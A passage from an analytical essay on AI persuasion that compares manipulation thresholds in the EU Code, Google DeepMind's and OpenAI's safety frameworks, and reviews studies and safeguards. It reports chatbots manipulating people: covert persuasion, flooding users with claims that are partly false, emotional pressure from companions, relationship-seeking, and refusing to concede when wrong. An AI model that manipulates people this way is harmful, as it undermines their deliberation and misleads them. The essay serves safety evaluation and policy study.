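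That example shows why this approach is hard to apply to political persuasion. If a chatbot moved ten million people by three points on a policy question, it might change the policy, yet none of them could easily show that it had harmed them. The Code deals with this better because its definition of harmful manipulation covers deliberate attempts to distort what people believe or do, whether the target is a whole population or a few people who make important decisions. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool, but developers who follow it must always assess this risk and three others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

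The Code's definition seems to reflect older worries about AI persuasion. It mentions personalized targeting twice but never the number of claims. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, however, facts and evidence mattered much more than personalization.

### Judging by process

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on how influence works. Akbulut and colleagues build on that work and distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

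Assessing a model's manipulative behaviour as well as its outcomes fits the common moral view that a chatbot wrongs a grieving widow if it tries to shame her into buying something, even if she doesn't buy it. It is also practical, because a developer can examine what a model writes before release but can't observe harm that hasn't happened yet, and causing serious harm in an experiment just to measure it would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues add that if manipulative behaviour predicts outcomes, developers could use it to estimate a model's impact in advance.

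Their results gave little support to that last idea, since frequent manipulative cues weren't reliably associated with success. Counting cues also misses much of what seems to persuade people. A long list of claims isn't one of the eight cues they count, so a model could overwhelm someone with claims, several of them wrong, and still get a low score for manipulation. A process test is a reasonable way to find bad behaviour, but a low score doesn't show that a model is unpersuasive or safe.

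### Judging by capability

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

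The case for a threshold rests on misuse. Someone who has stolen a model can change its prompt, retrain it and build a new interface, so the model's polite default manner offers no protection. A threshold also lets a company prepare before anyone comes to harm. For models that reach its manipulation threshold, Google recommends protection against theft at "security level 2+", which covers insider threats and well-resourced attackers other than states. It recommends nothing stricter because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself in other ways. Safeguards for the released model may include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification.

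But the threshold has no number, so it isn't clear whether a 14 pp shift on a policy question would be "substantial", or whether the 2 pp that remain some months later would be. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change a lot. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, and a vague threshold makes that problem worse.

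The stakes in the published tests are also far lower than in cases of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) connects its experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with the threshold, but participants risked at most a small bonus, so the results may not show whether an AI could persuade people to risk something as large as their pension.

### Leaving it to product policy

OpenAI took a different view when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI states in the framework that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't assess it against each one.

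Severity and irreversibility are probably the main obstacles to counting persuasion as a dangerous capability. A changed opinion about housing policy injures nobody, and most of the change fades within months. Persuasion could still help to start a war or decide an election, and fading opinions wouldn't undo either. But either outcome would depend on a long chain of events that would be hard to predict from a test of the model.

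OpenAI has a good argument for concentrating on how people use its models. A teacher and a propagandist may need the same ability to explain a policy, but they differ in whom they address, how honestly, and on what scale. A test before release can't show these differences, but monitoring might reveal a network of accounts producing messages for one candidate.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study. This objection is strong, because if the risk is too poorly understood to measure, that is a reason to study it.

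OpenAI partly reversed the decision in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But manipulation is the only one of the four without capability tiers, so it has no threshold that a model could cross. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing before it.

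Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI can't see what people do with another company's model or one they run themselves. And a companion that gradually becomes someone's only adviser may look like a successful product in the usage data.

### Matching the factors to the approaches

Claim production is the clearest candidate for a capability threshold. It seems to improve as models improve, and someone misusing a model can elicit it with one instruction. Evaluators should test it at full speed, because that is how people would encounter it, and then at human speed to learn how much limiting the speed would help.

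Warmth and confidence depend mostly on training and prompting. Developers can measure both in transcripts, so process tests are suitable if they target misleading uses. A warm tone is acceptable, as is a confident one when the evidence is good. Refusing to concede belongs in the same category, since an evaluator can easily check whether a model concedes when it is wrong.

The speaker label, repeated contact and devotion depend largely on the product, so a rule for the product can change them directly. A model shouldn't be classed as dangerous just because one company gave it a human name. But training can build a tendency to seek relationships into the model itself, so evaluators should test for that tendency before release, even though its effects will depend on memory and the app.

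### How much persuasion happens outside studies

Simon doubts that AI persuasion will matter as much as many people fear. He thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these two difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Using simulations, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, so they judged that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

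Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In the later tuition experiment, they had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video, while older chatbots had roughly matched one. If the cost of reaching people hasn't changed, the estimated cost per persuaded voter falls to between $32 and $49. That makes chatbots more attractive to campaigns, though a campaign still has to get voters to talk to one.

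Simon's point about attention is stronger than his point about settled views. Believers in conspiracy theories have settled views, yet a short chat lowered their confidence by more than 10 points. Attention remains a problem even for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. In the eight-week field experiment, most users seldom raised topics on which the chatbot could try to persuade them, and its covert arguments moved views by only about 1 point.

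The lack of a known mass campaign, by contrast, would be weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a covert campaign is under way, and that outsiders would have detected it with probability d. If nobody has detected one, the chance becomes

0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

The chance falls to about 2% if d is 90%, but only to 15% if d is 30%. The lower figure seems more realistic, because chats are private and a shift of a point or two would be hard to notice in an election result. AI companies can search their own records, so their failure to find a campaign would be stronger evidence that there wasn't one, at least on their own products.

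Simon's case rests on reasons to expect limited influence, not on silence of this kind, and the field experiment supports the main reason. But the case applies best to a campaign that tries to reach the whole public. A persuader who needs to influence one official, or a few hundred people who already confide in a companion, has less trouble getting attention. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, highlights the conclusion of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this capability, and adds that people who decline to choose are still making a choice.

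### Safeguards and what they cost

Limiting message length and speed has the best evidence of reducing persuasion, but it also reduced how much people felt they had learned, and it would restrict a health service as much as a propagandist. How much a limit hinders useful explanation depends on the subject. GPT-4 did no worse against conspiracy theories when it had to be brief, so an honest persuader with a few good facts may not need many words, though someone explaining a complicated tax reform probably does. A sensible compromise might be to keep replies short when the chatbot raises a political subject itself, and let users ask for more.

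Accuracy training hinders honest persuaders the least, but it may not reduce persuasion much, because false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9 or 10 inaccurate claims per conversation. If training removed these without replacing them, persuasion would fall by about 3 pp, at the estimated 0.30 pp per claim. If the model made accurate claims instead, persuasion might not fall at all, but people would at least stop learning things that aren't true.

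Accuracy training should help most when the position itself is false. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, all but one of the models' concessions came when they were defending a wrong answer. A model that didn't invent support would run out of arguments sooner. Accuracy training wouldn't prevent a misleading selection of true facts, so developers would also need to train for balance when a user asks for information rather than advocacy. An openly partisan chatbot could still argue for one side.

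The benefit of limiting relationship-seeking is less certain, since nobody has shown that attachment makes arguments more persuasive. The downside is easier to estimate. Over four weeks, people felt about 10 points less understood by relationship-avoiding models than by relationship-seeking ones, but found them just as helpful. A general limit would therefore make chatbots less pleasant without making them much less useful. The downside might be greater in a programme to help people stop smoking, where they need a reason to keep coming back.

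A narrower rule could forbid chatbots from claiming that they exist for the user, need the user's care or will suffer if the user leaves. An honest persuader has little need for such claims. The wellness companion Flourish never used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, so a companion app can evidently work without it.

Disclosure is easy to add, but its effect depends on what is disclosed. An AI label hardly changes how persuasive a policy message is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points, though a similar warning made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiment. Disclosing the intent to persuade would also reduce honest persuaders' influence, but only over people who would rather have known.
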